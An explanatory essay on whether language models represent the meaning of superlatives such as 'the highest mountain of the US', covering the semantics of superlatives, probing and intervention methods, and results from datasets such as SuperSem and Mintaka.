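# Do language models represent the meaning of superlatives and of qualifiers such as "of the US"?

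## What does "the highest mountain of the US" mean, and what would it take to represent it?

A superlative, such as "the highest mountain" or "the least populous state", picks out the member of a set with the most or least of some property. English forms superlatives with *-est*, *most* or *least*, and speakers often add a phrase such as "of the US" that changes which thing the superlative picks out. Large language models usually answer common superlative questions correctly, but a model that can name the highest mountain of the US may fail on a question with almost the same wording.

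A model might arrive at the right answer, Denali, in two broad ways. It might have one internal state that corresponds to "highest" and another that corresponds to "of the US", and combine them. Or its training text might have put the name Denali next to those words so often that the model produces it without comparing heights. Few experiments test this directly on superlatives. Most of the relevant studies have models compare two things or recall a single fact. They use freely downloadable models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), which are much less capable than the strongest models of 2026.

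### The meaning as a procedure

One way to give the meaning of "the highest mountain of the US" is as a recipe. Take all the mountains there are. Keep the ones in the US. Order them by height and return the top one. Mathematicians write the last step as an argmax, the item at which some quantity is greatest:

the highest mountain of the US = argmax of height(x), for x in the set of mountains in the US

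The things among which the superlative picks are the comparison set. The property that orders them, here height, is the dimension. "Of the US" is a qualifier, and in this phrase it narrows the comparison set. If the qualifier changes and everything else stays put, the answer moves:

| Phrase | Comparison set | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| the highest mountain | all mountains on Earth | Mount Everest, about 8,849 m |
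| the highest mountain of the US | mountains in the 50 states | Denali, about 6,190 m |
| the highest mountain of the contiguous US | mountains in the 48 adjoining states | Mount Whitney, about 4,421 m |

Finding the highest mountain of the US requires narrowing the set to US mountains before picking the highest, even though "highest" comes before "of the US" in the phrase. Someone who picks the highest mountain first gets Everest, which is in Asia, so applying "of the US" afterwards leaves no mountain.

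Linguists usually state the meaning with a threshold. Krasikova (2012), in *Definiteness in Superlatives*, reports a standard entry for *-est* that goes back to the linguist Irene Heim. The ending combines with a comparison set C and an adjective such as "high", and the result is true of a thing x if there is some degree that x reaches and nothing else in C reaches. For Denali, 6,000 metres is such a degree. The second-highest mountain in the US, Mount Saint Elias, is about 5,489 metres high, so any height between the two summits would also work as the threshold. If two mountains tied for first, no threshold would separate them and neither would be "the highest".

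Heim also gave three conditions for the phrase to make sense, which Penka (2010) lists: x must belong to C, every member of C must have the property to some degree, and C must contain at least one other member. "Everest is the highest mountain of the US" fails the first condition, regardless of Everest's height, because Everest is not in C.

The highest member of a set is therefore also the highest member of any smaller set within it that includes that member and at least one other. Denali is the highest mountain in North America, so it must also be the highest in the US and in Alaska. The reverse does not always hold. Mount Whitney is the highest mountain in California and in the contiguous US, but not in the US as a whole, which includes Alaska. Bumford and Sharvit (2022), in *Negative Polarity Items in definite superlatives*, prove the inference from larger to smaller sets for one common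 definition of *-est*, and show with a toy case that it fails in the other direction (2 is the highest of 1 and 2, but not of 1, 2 and 3). They use the proof to explain why English allows "the highest grade John ever got" but not "the grade John ever got". Researchers can use the same inference to test a language model with pairs of questions whose answers must be consistent with each other, whatever the true heights are.

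The comparison set may not need to be a separate part of a superlative's meaning. Bumford and Sharvit compare two definitions of *-est*. One takes the noun ("mountain") as a separate input. The other includes the noun in the measuring relation, so that *-est* applies to something like "is a mountain at least this high". The two definitions give the same results for ordinary phrases. Dobrovie-Sorin and Giurgea (2023), in *Superlatives without covert comparison classes*, also argue for doing without an unspoken comparison set in some analyses. So an experimenter who looks inside a model for a separate "set of US mountains" and finds none has not shown that the model lacks the meaning, because the model could reach the same answers by representing the set and the measurement together.

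### What "of the US" can do

In "the rivers of the US", the qualifier narrows the set of all rivers to those in the US. Coppock and Bogal-Allbritten interpret "the highest mountain in Arizona" in the same way, as the mountain higher than all other mountains in Arizona.

"The capital of the US" works differently. "Capital" is a relational noun, meaning that a city is a capital only by being the capital of something, and "of the US" names that something. If the phrase instead narrowed the set of capital cities to those located in the US, the result would include Sacramento, Austin and the 48 other state capitals. Finding the answer, Washington, means looking up one country's entry in a relation, without ranking any candidates. Much of the research on factual recall uses capitals. If a model handles "capital of France" and "capital of Peru" perfectly, that is evidence about how it completes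 relations, and it carries over only partly to "highest mountain of Peru".

An "of" phrase can also name the thing being compared. *Children's Interpretation of Superlatives in Full and Fragment Answers* (Tieu and Shen, 2022) discusses the sentence "Donkey bought the biggest photo of Kangaroo". It can mean that Donkey bought the biggest of all the Kangaroo photos, or that Donkey bought a bigger Kangaroo photo than the other shoppers did. In some languages it can also mean that, of the photos Donkey bought, the biggest one showed Kangaroo and not Hippo. English allows that last meaning mainly in questions such as "Who did Donkey buy the biggest photo of?" When Tieu and Shen paired full sentences with pictures that fitted only this meaning, 21 of 24 adults rejected most of the sentences, while 14 of 24 children (aged three to six) accepted most of them. So adults and young children can agree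 on what "biggest" means and still differ on which set of things an "of" phrase tells them to compare.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Some superlatives don't specify the dimension of comparison. The largest US state is Alaska by area and California by population. A model that sometimes answers "Alaska" and sometimes "California" may be choosing a different dimension each time, and both answers are defensible. A test that accepts only one of them would measure which dimension the model chose rather than whether it understands "largest".

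Other superlatives leave the comparison set open. In *Comparative Superlatives*, Szabolcsi (1986) distinguished two readings of "John climbed the highest mountain". On the absolute reading, John climbed Mount Everest. On the second reading, he climbed a higher mountain than anyone else did, though it may not be very high. Szabolcsi called this second reading "comparative", but most linguists now call it "relative" because all superlatives involve comparison, as Dobrovie-Sorin and Giurgea (2023) point out in *A Quantificational-Determiner Analysis of Est in Relative Superlatives*.

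Szabolcsi argues that what a superlative compares depends on the grammar of the sentence, so the ambiguity can't come only from which mountains the speaker has in mind. "Who got the fewest letters from Peter?" compares recipients, "From whom did John get the fewest letters?" compares senders, and "When did John get the fewest letters from Peter?" compares times. If context alone determined the comparison, it should vary more freely than this. Stress has a similar effect in English. In Bumford and Sharvit's example, "JOHN gave Mary the highest grade" compares John with other graders, while "John gave MARY the highest grade" compares Mary with other students.

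Heim (1999) worked out both kinds of account. In the contextual account, the relative reading ranks only the mountains that somebody relevant climbed. In the structural account, *-est* applies to a larger part of the sentence and ranks the climbers. Krasikova presents the case that is hardest for the contextual account to explain. Suppose John needs to climb a 6,000-metre mountain, Bill a 4,000-metre one and Mary a 3,000-metre one, and none of them has a particular mountain in mind. "John needs to climb the highest mountain" is true on one reading, but there are no particular mountains to compare. The structural account can still compare the three people by what they need to climb.

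The question "What is the highest mountain of the US?" has only the absolute reading, because it doesn't mention anyone climbing a mountain. But in tests built on short stories, a question like "Who climbed the highest mountain?" has more than one reading, so the answer key must be based on a reading chosen beforehand.

It also matters for how to interpret mistakes. In an experiment by Arii (2011), Japanese-speaking children heard that a rabbit had climbed the highest mountain, when the rabbit had climbed a higher mountain than two other animals but no animal had climbed the tallest one. Adults accepted the sentence every time, but children accepted it only 33 to 40% of the time and often pointed at the unclimbed mountain. In *Climbing the highest mountain*, Tieu and Shen (2021) ran a version with 24 English-speaking children aged three to six, in which an explicit question ("Who will climb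 the highest mountain?") made the right comparison set obvious. These children did not differ significantly from adults. Tieu and Shen suspect that children in the earlier studies had trouble constructing the comparison set. A language model that gets a superlative wrong could likewise represent the word's meaning correctly but apply it to the wrong set, and the error rate alone would not distinguish this from getting the meaning wrong.

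### How a transformer produces an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains plainly how a transformer works, and the explanation is easy to apply to the prompt "The highest mountain of the US is".

The model first splits the text into word-pieces, which are whole words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. A long stack of layers then revises every list, one layer after another. The list for one word-piece at one layer is called a hidden state. Within each layer, attention moves information from earlier word-pieces to later ones, so the hidden state at "US" can include information from "highest" and "mountain". A small neural network then transforms each hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model converts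 the hidden state of the final word-piece into a probability for every possible next word-piece. A good model gives "Denali" a high probability here. To write more than one word-piece, the program picks a likely candidate, adds it to the text and runs the process again.

Because information flows only from earlier word-pieces to later ones, the hidden state at "mountain" is the same whether the sentence continues with "of the US" or "of Nepal". The model cannot have narrowed the set of mountains to one country at that point. It has to combine "highest" with "of the US" at "US" or later, and the result has to reach the final word-piece by the last layer. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can instead list mountains and their heights as text, then use that list to find the answer. The same model can therefore use quite different processes to give a one-word answer and to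 answer after a page of working.

Training does not specify how the model produces its answer. The main phase repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word-piece in a text slightly more probable, and a later phase adjusts the model toward responses that people rate highly. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that some critics confuse a system's goal with its method when they conclude that a model cannot really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans ended up tracking the truth at least some of the time. Their argument seems right, but by the same distinction, the goal of predicting "Denali" does not force a model to compare heights.

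Researchers mainly use two tools to study a model's hidden states. A probe is a simple, separate model that they train to predict some piece of information from the hidden states alone, without the prompt. To probe for height, one could collect a model's hidden states for a few thousand mountain names, train the probe to predict the true heights of most of the mountains, and test it on the rest. In an intervention, researchers deliberately change a hidden state and check whether the output changes as predicted.

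### Three routes to "Denali"

A model could arrive at the right answer in at least three ways.

It could recall a stored answer. Somewhere in its parameters, "highest mountain of the US" goes with "Denali", as an entry in a table.

A model could arrive at "Denali" by word association. "Mountain" and "US" together make famous American mountains probable, and Denali is among the most famous. "Highest" would add little beyond a general association with records.

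Or the model could combine a representation of height, a representation of being in the US, and an operation that selects the top item in an ordered set.

On the familiar question all three give the same word. They come apart on unfamiliar ones. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the point with a multiplication table that runs to 12 × 12. It returns every entry perfectly and has nothing to offer on 13 × 12, while a system that represents numbers and can combine them should manage. For superlatives, the counterpart of 13 × 12 is a question whose answer no training text contains. Suppose a prompt invents five peaks, gives each a height and puts them in random order. A model that only recalls stored answers has no entry for them. A model that only associates has no famous name to lean on, so it will fall back on something else, such as whichever peak came first.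 Fame and order of mention are examples of shortcut cues, surface features that predict the model's answer without being the property in question. Only composition should get the invented peaks right whatever the order. (Even then, finding the largest of five numbers on the page is easier than ranking real mountains by heights the model has stored, so success here shows that the model can perform the operation. It does not show that the model used it for Denali.)

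Questions about real but obscure places also help, though their results are less certain. Yetman notes that it is hard to know whether a large model's training data included a given test, and this gets harder as models train on more text.

Yetman cites two experiments as evidence that models can go beyond a table. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer only on move sequences from the board game Othello. Even when they held back a quarter of the game tree from training, 99.98% of its moves on ordinary games were legal. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed a GPT model 60 pairs of colour codes and colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. When they rotated the colour space, which made every pairing new but preserved the relations between colours, the figure was 36%. With random pairings,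 it fell to 13%. A plain table cannot explain either result. However, neither experiment involves superlatives, and a board game has far stricter rules than geography does.

A defender of memorisation can argue that models do approximate retrieval, in which inputs that share features go into the same bucket and get the same output. Yetman's example is a crude English-to-French translator that sorts words by their letter pairs. The word "kitty" is not in its data, but it outputs *chaton* because "kitty" overlaps most with "kitten". Yetman replies that the buckets are themselves learned representations of features of the input, so approximate retrieval is a version of the representational view rather than an alternative to it. This answers the claim that models represent nothing, but it doesn't show that they represent the meaning of "highest". The translator represents letter pairs, not kittens.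 Similarly, a model that sorts questions by "US" and "mountain" and returns a famous name would represent fame or topic, but nothing in it would correspond to height. To tell whether a model represents height, we need to know which features its buckets sort by.

A model that recalls an answer may still understand "highest". People who know that Everest is the highest mountain on Earth usually just remember it, and they still know what the word means. A child who has memorized 7 × 8 may also understand multiplication, which we could test by asking for 13 × 12. Similarly, a model can recall the answer for the US and compose one for Slovenia. Wrong answers are also weak evidence, because a model that composes correctly can still give a wrong answer if it has the wrong height for Denali. Whether a model has the meaning of "highest" depends on what it can do over a range of questions, so no single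 answer, right or wrong, can settle it.

### When does an internal state represent something?

If a probe can read mountain heights from a model's hidden states, those states carry information about height, but the model may still not represent height. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) illustrates this difference with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without the tree representing its age. The tree has no process that uses the rings as information about its age.

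Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on ideas common among philosophers of cognitive science to set out three criteria for when a neural network's internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in doing its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. They are valuable here because each comes with an experiment.

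For information, the experiment is a probe. Harding measures information as the drop in uncertainty about a property Z once one knows the hidden state h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which measures how uncertain its value is, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing h. A probe that predicts Z well from h on examples outside its training set gives a lower bound on the difference, H(Z) − H(Z | h).

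To test for use, the researcher blurs the information about Z in the hidden state, leaves everything else as intact as possible, and checks whether the answer gets worse in the expected way. Harding's example is the sentence opening "the man with the children", after which a model strongly prefers "is" to "are". Blurring the information about singular and plural should make the two about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has damaged something else. For superlatives, the researcher could blur height while the model completes "The highest mountain of the US is". The model should then divide its probability between Denali and other American mountains. If it answers "Everest", the researcher has probably blurred the information about the qualifier by mistake.

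To test for misrepresentation, Harding starts from a wrong answer, changes the hidden state so that it carries the correct value, and checks whether the output improves. Suppose a model says that Mount Whitney is the highest mountain of the US. It may have Denali's height wrong, or it may have taken "the US" to mean the contiguous states. Correcting each in turn would show which. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a network that judges whether two inputs are the same. If its internal state for "same" is active for two different inputs and the network then outputs the wrong label, misrepresentation is a natural explanation for the error. This case is fairly close to "higher than", because sameness is also a relation between things.

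Yetman accepts criteria much like the first two but rejects the third, because errors in a representation and errors in behaviour need not go together. If a map of Toronto has only the highways right, a driver who stays on them does as well as with a perfect map. A driver who has a perfect map but holds the compass backwards gets lost every time. Similarly, a model that reliably gave the lowest mountain in reply to "highest" would score zero, but it would clearly have mountains ordered by height and would just be picking from the wrong end. Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to one task. A map of Toronto should help with any trip across the city, and by the same reasoning a representation of height should help a model respond to "Is Denali higher than Mount Rainier?" and "Name a mountain over 6,000 metres" as well as to questions about the highest mountain.

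Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards are for a model's beliefs about whether sentences are true, which differ a little from representations of meaning. A model could believe that Denali is the highest mountain of the US without understanding "highest" at all, just as a person can learn a sentence by rote. The standards still adapt well to representations of meaning.

Accuracy requires that what a researcher decodes from the model is mostly correct on questions the model should be able to answer. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because a probe can be accurate by detecting another property that coincides with the target. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that seemed to detect true sentences on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. A probe for height could similarly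 be detecting fame, since very high mountains tend to be famous.

Coherence requires a model to treat logically related claims consistently. If a model accepted "seven is larger than two" but rejected "two is smaller than or equal to seven", it would be hard to say what it believed. Coherence is a weak test on its own, since a model can be coherently wrong, or can coherently track something other than truth, such as what most Westerners believe.

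Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model with one scheme for mountains and another for rivers would still be tracking something in each, but researchers would have a harder time finding it. For superlatives, uniformity seems to be more than a pragmatic requirement, because English uses the same *-est* for mountains, rivers and people. A model with a separate method for each subject would lack the general operation that *-est* expresses.

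The use criterion is close to Harding's criterion of the same name. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with a hypothetical shopper choosing between record players at $50 and $75. Pushing the model's internal state for "75 is bigger than 50" toward falsehood should make it recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one. They consider a misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes, because a model that represents truth at all can assign a sentence the wrong truth value.

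### Tests for superlatives

These criteria translate into tests that an experimenter could run on "the highest mountain of the US".

1. Change only the qualifier. The answers should go from Everest to Denali to Mount Whitney as the comparison set shrinks, and the same should happen with sets that few people write about.
2. Change only the superlative. "Lowest" and "second highest" should pick different members of the same set, and "largest by area" should part from "largest by population".
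3. Set fame against height. Mount Saint Elias is over a thousand metres higher than Mount Rainier and much less famous, so a model that leans on fame will get this pair wrong.
4. Invent the set. Made-up peaks with stated heights rule out recall, and shuffling their order exposes a preference for the first or last one.
5. Check consistency, which is agreement among answers whose true values are logically tied. The winner for North America should win for the US if it is in the US. The model's direct answer (what it says when asked for the highest) should match its implied answer (what follows from the heights it gives one mountain at a time).
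6. Train a probe for height, and another for being in the US, and test both on mountains that were not in the training data. Then check that the height probe still works among mountains of equal fame.
7. Intervene. Raising the height in one mountain's hidden state should make that mountain win more often. Swapping the country should change the set. Neither change should affect what the model says about the capital.
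8. Repeat the tests with rivers, buildings and populations, to see whether one mechanism serves them all.

The tests that use only questions and answers work on any model, including the strongest commercial ones. Probes and interventions require access to hidden states, which outside researchers have only for models whose parameters are public.

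## Do models read superlatives correctly in text?

A model that gets a superlative question wrong may have misread the question, or read it correctly but lacked a fact, such as Denali's height. One way to test reading alone is to show a model a text and ask what the superlative in it compares, since the model can answer without knowing any heights.

### A dataset of superlatives

Pyatkin, Webber and colleagues (2025), in *Superlatives in Context*, collected 3,146 superlatives from Wikipedia, Wikinews, Amazon reviews, dialogues and five novels. For each one, an annotator filled in a set of slots that together spell out its meaning. The dataset's name is SuperSem. One passage in it describes a rise in the number of people in Romania who pay with Visa cards, and then names Visa Gold as the most popular card. The main slots for "most popular" look like this:

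| Slot | What it holds | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Target | the thing the superlative picks out | Visa Gold |
| Comparison set | the things among which it picks | Visa cards that people in Romania paid with in 2004 |
| Property | the dimension | popularity |
| Orientation | most or least | positive (most) |
| Rank | position in the order | 1 |

"Smallest" would get a negative orientation, and "the second biggest port" would get rank 2.

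The sentence with the superlative doesn't mention Romania or paying, so the annotator had to take both from the sentence before. SuperSem calls this kind of superlative "implicit". About 42% of the superlatives are implicit in some way. The share is 56% in dialogue and 30% in Wikipedia, where writers more often state the whole comparison in one sentence.

Annotators could also use a slot marked OF for restrictions that come from a noun, as in "writers OF=the ancient world". Another passage calls English "the largest single language", with 2.3 million articles, and the comparison set is annotated as "single languages OF=Wikipedia". Without that restriction, a reader might think the sentence ranks languages by number of speakers. The OF slot is the closest thing in SuperSem to "of the US", but the task is often harder than interpreting "the highest mountain of the US", because the annotator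 has to find the qualifier elsewhere in the text rather than in the phrase itself.

### How GPT-4 did

In 2023 and 2024, Pyatkin and colleagues gave GPT-4 texts from SuperSem and asked, "What is being compared to what here with the superlative?" People then judged whether its answers named the right target and comparison set.

| What GPT-4 saw | Target right | Comparison set right |
|---|---|---|
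| Single sentences, all superlatives | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| Single sentences, implicit superlatives only | 87.1% | 69.7% |
| Whole paragraphs, implicit superlatives only | 84.0% | 62.9% |

GPT-4 got the comparison set right for about 84% of the explicit superlatives, assuming that implicit ones made up 42% of the test sentences, as they do in the whole dataset. These results are old, and current models are much more capable.

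GPT-4 did worse with the whole paragraph, even though it contains the missing information, probably because a complete answer then has to include more restrictions. In one book review, the reviewer picks a favourite, Mona, from all the characters except the main ones. GPT-4 answered that the superlative compared Mona with all other characters. It identified the target and the general kind of thing being compared, but it left out the exclusion of the main characters and didn't mention which book the characters were from. The same mistake with "the highest mountain of the contiguous US" would drop "contiguous" and give Denali instead of Mount Whitney.

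GPT-4 also failed to recognise any superlative comparison in 16% of the test sentences, usually replying that the sentence made no direct comparison. This seems inconsistent with its naming 89% of targets correctly, since a model that missed the comparison in 16% of sentences could get at most 84% of targets right. The two figures may come from different prompts, because Pyatkin and colleagues also tried prompts that marked the superlative.

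### What the scores measure

Human annotators often disagreed too. When one of the researchers annotated 30 of the superlatives again, the new comparison set exactly matched the old one only 33% of the time. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the order in which annotators listed the parts and to small choices such as whether to include "the".

This matters a lot for exact-match scores. The researchers trained T5-3B, an older model with 3 billion parameters, to fill in the slots, and its comparison sets exactly matched the annotators' 31% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. GPT-4, given only three examples of the notation, matched them 4% of the time. But people accepted 32.6% of its answers in this notation for the implicit superlatives. So the exact-match score mostly measures whether a model has learned to write comparison sets the way SuperSem's annotators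 do.

It also makes comparison sets look harder, relative to the other slots, than they are. With the preceding paragraph as context, T5 got the orientation right 87% of the time, the dimension 70% and the comparison set 31%. The figures for people were 100%, 77% and 33%. By this rough standard, T5 was about as close to human agreement on the comparison set as on the other slots.

GPT-4's 77.9% and 62.9% don't have this problem, because people judged those answers by their meaning. But both figures depend on which superlatives count as implicit, and annotators agreed on that only 73% of the time. Some of their disagreement was about substance. When an event such as paying restricted the set, their entries for details such as who paid and where overlapped by at least half in only 45% of cases.

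A good score on explicit superlatives is also weak evidence of understanding, because a model could explain "Denali is the highest mountain of the US" as "Denali is being compared with other US mountains by height" just by rearranging the words. With an implicit superlative, the model has to work out which earlier words belong to the comparison, so the 62.9% is more informative. T5 could do some of this after training. Pyatkin and colleagues gave it 20 ambiguous sentences with added context that favoured either the absolute or the relative reading. It always produced the absolute reading when the context favoured it, and produced the relative reading in 87% of the cases where the context favoured that one.

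### From "tall" to "tallest"

"Tallest" contains "tall", so a model that represents the meaning of the superlative should also represent something about the scale behind the adjective. In *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*, Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) tested whether models represent "awesome" as stronger than "good" and "hot" as stronger than "warm". For two families of small models, BERT and RoBERTa, they subtracted the hidden state for the weakest word on a scale from the one for the strongest, and averaged the differences over many scales. This gave a single direction for "more intense", which they used to rank the words in a different dataset.

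The best models ordered 70%, 75% and 97% of word pairs correctly on three datasets. Older word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context, reached 69% and 84% on the last two, so much of this knowledge doesn't require a modern language model. A direction found from one group of scales also works on others, which is encouraging because a representation of *-est* would need to be just as general. But recognizing that "awesome" is stronger than "good" requires knowledge about words, which isn't enough to determine which of two mountains is higher.

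Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4 with prompts because its hidden states are not public. It correctly identified the stronger adjective in 67 to 85% of pairs, depending on the dataset. They then tested it on inferences that people draw from weaker words. One question was whether Mary, who says that rain is likely, thinks it is not certain. Most people in the original experiments answered yes to that question, though they answered no to about three quarters of such questions overall. GPT-4 answered no to at least 90%, and it did worse than Flan-T5 models a small fraction of its size. Its explanation was that "likely" doesn't rule out certainty, which is logically correct, but people usually take "likely" to imply "not certain".

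In *MASP*, Gao, Ding and Liu (2025) extended this work to adjectives with modifiers, such as "very tall" and "slightly tall". A typical item states that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short. The model must then decide whether it follows that a plant of another height is "very tall". The heights run from 60 to 140 cm in steps of 2 cm. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and collected answers from 80 people in Chinese and 40 in English.

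Both people and models required a taller plant for "very tall" than for "tall". They differed on modifiers that weaken the adjective, such as "slightly". People applied "slightly tall" mainly to plants in the middle of the range, around 110 cm, and less to taller ones, while models were more likely to use it the taller the plant was. In English, GPT-4o's answers correlated with people's at 0.82 for "very" and 0.70 for "slightly".

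Gao and colleagues' conclusion that models fail to understand weakening modifiers seems too strong, because people and models had different tasks. People filled in a range ("between … cm and … cm"), so they had to give an upper limit. Models judged one height at a time, based on what followed from the premise. A 135 cm plant is at least slightly tall, so "yes" is a defensible answer, just as "likely" doesn't rule out "certain". The models may represent the scale correctly but interpret "slightly" more literally than people do.

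The results on negation ("not very tall") are even less clear. Gao and colleagues report in the abstract that models fail on it, but in the results section they find that models understand it. They collected no human answers for negation and compared the models with a theoretical prediction instead.

None of this tests superlatives directly, and "tallest" is in one way easier than "slightly tall". A model only has to put the heights in order to find the tallest plant, while "slightly tall" depends on where "tall" begins and how far above that point "slightly" still applies.

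### Are superlative questions harder than others?

The largest study of question wording suggests that questions with superlatives aren't harder for models. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. About 8% of the questions contained a superlative. GPT-4o answered six paraphrases of each question, and the researchers called a question risky if at least four of the answers were wrong. Questions with a superlative had slightly lower odds of error (an odds ratio of 0.90), and were about 3 percentage points less likely to be risky than otherwise similar questions. Underspecified questions, by contrast, were about 20 points more likely to be risky.

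The study also comes close to testing qualifiers. It marked whether each question named a time, place or other condition, as "of the US" does. Whether a question named one made almost no difference, at most 0.3 percentage points.

Watson and colleagues only observed which features went together with errors, so the small advantage for superlatives may come from the choice of questions. Many of their questions came with a passage or a list of possible answers. Trivia writers probably also favour famous record-holders, which a model can recall without comparing anything. The analysis adjusts for vagueness, so it may leave out many of the errors caused by superlatives that don't specify a dimension, such as "the largest state". The study does show that the word "largest" by itself doesn't seem to confuse GPT-4o.

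Sen, Aji and Saffari (2022) asked crowd workers to write the questions for *Mintaka*, a set of 20,000 on eight topics. Its superlative category has 2,000 questions about the maximum or minimum of some attribute, such as "Who was the youngest tribute in the Hunger Games?" The best system they tested, a version of T5 trained on Mintaka, got 38% of the questions right across all categories.

T5's wrong answers were often close to the right ones. For the second Marvel Cinematic Universe film, T5 answered *Thor: The Dark World*, the eighth film in the series. A system that looked up Wikipedia passages answered *Iron Man*, which came first. A third system, Rigel, followed database links from the series to all its films but had no way to sort them. In the recipe for "the highest mountain of the US", this means Rigel could build the comparison set but not find the top item in it. T5 may have had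 the right set in the wrong order, or it may just have associated "Marvel" with a Marvel film.

Models can also use shortcuts to answer questions in Mintaka. Its most common answers include California (102 times) and Alaska (88 times), so a model that answered "Alaska" to every superlative question about US states would probably get a fair number right.

Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026) found another such cue, described in *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*. They had T5, Mistral and Mixtral models generate many candidate answers to Mintaka questions, then trained simple programs to pick the best one. One of the most useful measurements they took from a database of facts was how central a candidate was in the network linking it to the things in the question. This helps to pick the right answer without using the height, age or other property the question asks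 about. Their result covers several types of question together, so it doesn't show how much the cue helps with superlatives.

Both of these 2026 studies tested models released before 2026. GPT-4o is from 2024, and the models that Salnikov and colleagues used are even older. The error rates in these studies are therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest current models perform.

### Misreading or missing facts?

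If a model fails because it lacks a fact, supplying the fact should help. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023) tests this on Mintaka by retrieving related facts from a database and adding them to the prompt. Averaged over the models tested, this improved accuracy on superlatives and every other category except comparatives. For comparative questions, such as whether LeBron James or Steph Curry has won more MVP awards, the system had trouble finding the relevant facts.

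The improvement on superlatives suggests that models had read at least some of the questions correctly but lacked the facts to answer them. However, the added facts may have helped only by including the right answer, which would make the model more likely to output it.

Salnikov and colleagues found that when a model's first answer was wrong, the right one was often among its top 10 to 40. A right answer far down the list doesn't show that the model understood the question. Even a model that was only listing famous American mountains would almost certainly include Denali in 40 guesses at the highest mountain of the US.

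Mintaka's data could be used for a better test. For each superlative question, the crowd workers also wrote down the number that makes the answer correct, such as 2,341 miles for the Missouri River. Suppose a model answers "the Mississippi" when asked for the longest river in the US. A researcher could ask again with a list of rivers, their lengths and their countries. If the model switches to the Missouri, it probably lacked the right figure before. If it chooses the Amazon, it is ignoring "in the US". If it still answers "the Mississippi", it may be relying on the more famous name.

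## How do you measure a model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong?

A model's answers to a few hundred superlative questions are much better evidence of understanding than any single answer, but reporting only the percentage of right answers discards most of that evidence.

### Two models that score 70%

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 superlative questions right. One has memorised the answers to the 70 most common questions and gives a famous name for the other 30. The other compares heights, lengths and populations, but its figures are imprecise, so it goes wrong mainly when the top two candidates are close. Only the second model grasps superlatives, though imprecisely, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model understands them.

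A model that has memorised the answers should fail on obscure comparison sets even when the winner is far ahead, while a model that compares the candidates should fail on close contests, even widely discussed ones.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared the errors that people and neural networks made in recognizing altered pictures, such as line drawings. Two networks tended to fail on the same pictures, even more than two people did. But on line drawings, the overlap between the networks' errors and people's errors was close to chance. Geirhos and colleagues take this as a sign that people and networks use different strategies. Matching errors would not have proved that the strategies were the same, because two sorting programs can use different algorithms and always produce the same output.

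A good exam score means more for a person than for a model. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. If models misunderstand in other ways, the same questions may not be enough. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. It also misjudged whether a given example fitted the concept a little over a quarter of the time. (The published rate for this task is 55%, on a scale where coin-flipping scores 100%.)

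Some of these failures may have other causes, such as difficulty finding rhymes, and the models are from 2024 and early 2025. Still, a model that can explain what "highest" means may not be able to apply it.

### What the wrong answers look like

Wrong answers to superlative questions can be sorted into six types:

| Error | Question and wrong answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong end of the scale | Least populous US state? California | The model orders states by population but takes the top instead of the bottom |
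| Wrong dimension | Least populous US state? Rhode Island | The model orders states by area |
| Qualifier ignored | Highest mountain of the contiguous US? Denali | "Contiguous" did not narrow the comparison set |
| Near miss in rank | Least populous US state? Vermont | The model compares populations, but one of its figures is slightly off |
| Famous but irrelevant name | Highest mountain of the US? Mount Rushmore | The model associates words and does not use height |
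| Refusal | Highest mountain of Slovenia? "I'm not sure" | The model lacks a figure, or its training discourages uncertain answers |

Each of these errors has other explanations. California is the most populous state but also one of the most famous, so a model that ignored population could give the same answer. Rhode Island may come up because many texts call it the smallest state. Denali could come from word association, and Vermont from a memorised list of small states.

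Follow-up questions can distinguish between some of these explanations. A model that has swapped the two ends of the scale should answer "Wyoming" when asked for the most populous state, while one that just favours famous states should answer "California" whether asked for the most or the least populous state.

It also helps to count how often a model's wrong answers are runners-up, over many questions. A question about the least populous state has 49 wrong answers, so a model that guessed at random would give the runner-up in only about 2% of its errors. If runners-up made up 30% of the errors on such questions, random guessing could not explain it. Word association still might explain it, because texts that name a record-holder often mention the runner-up too.

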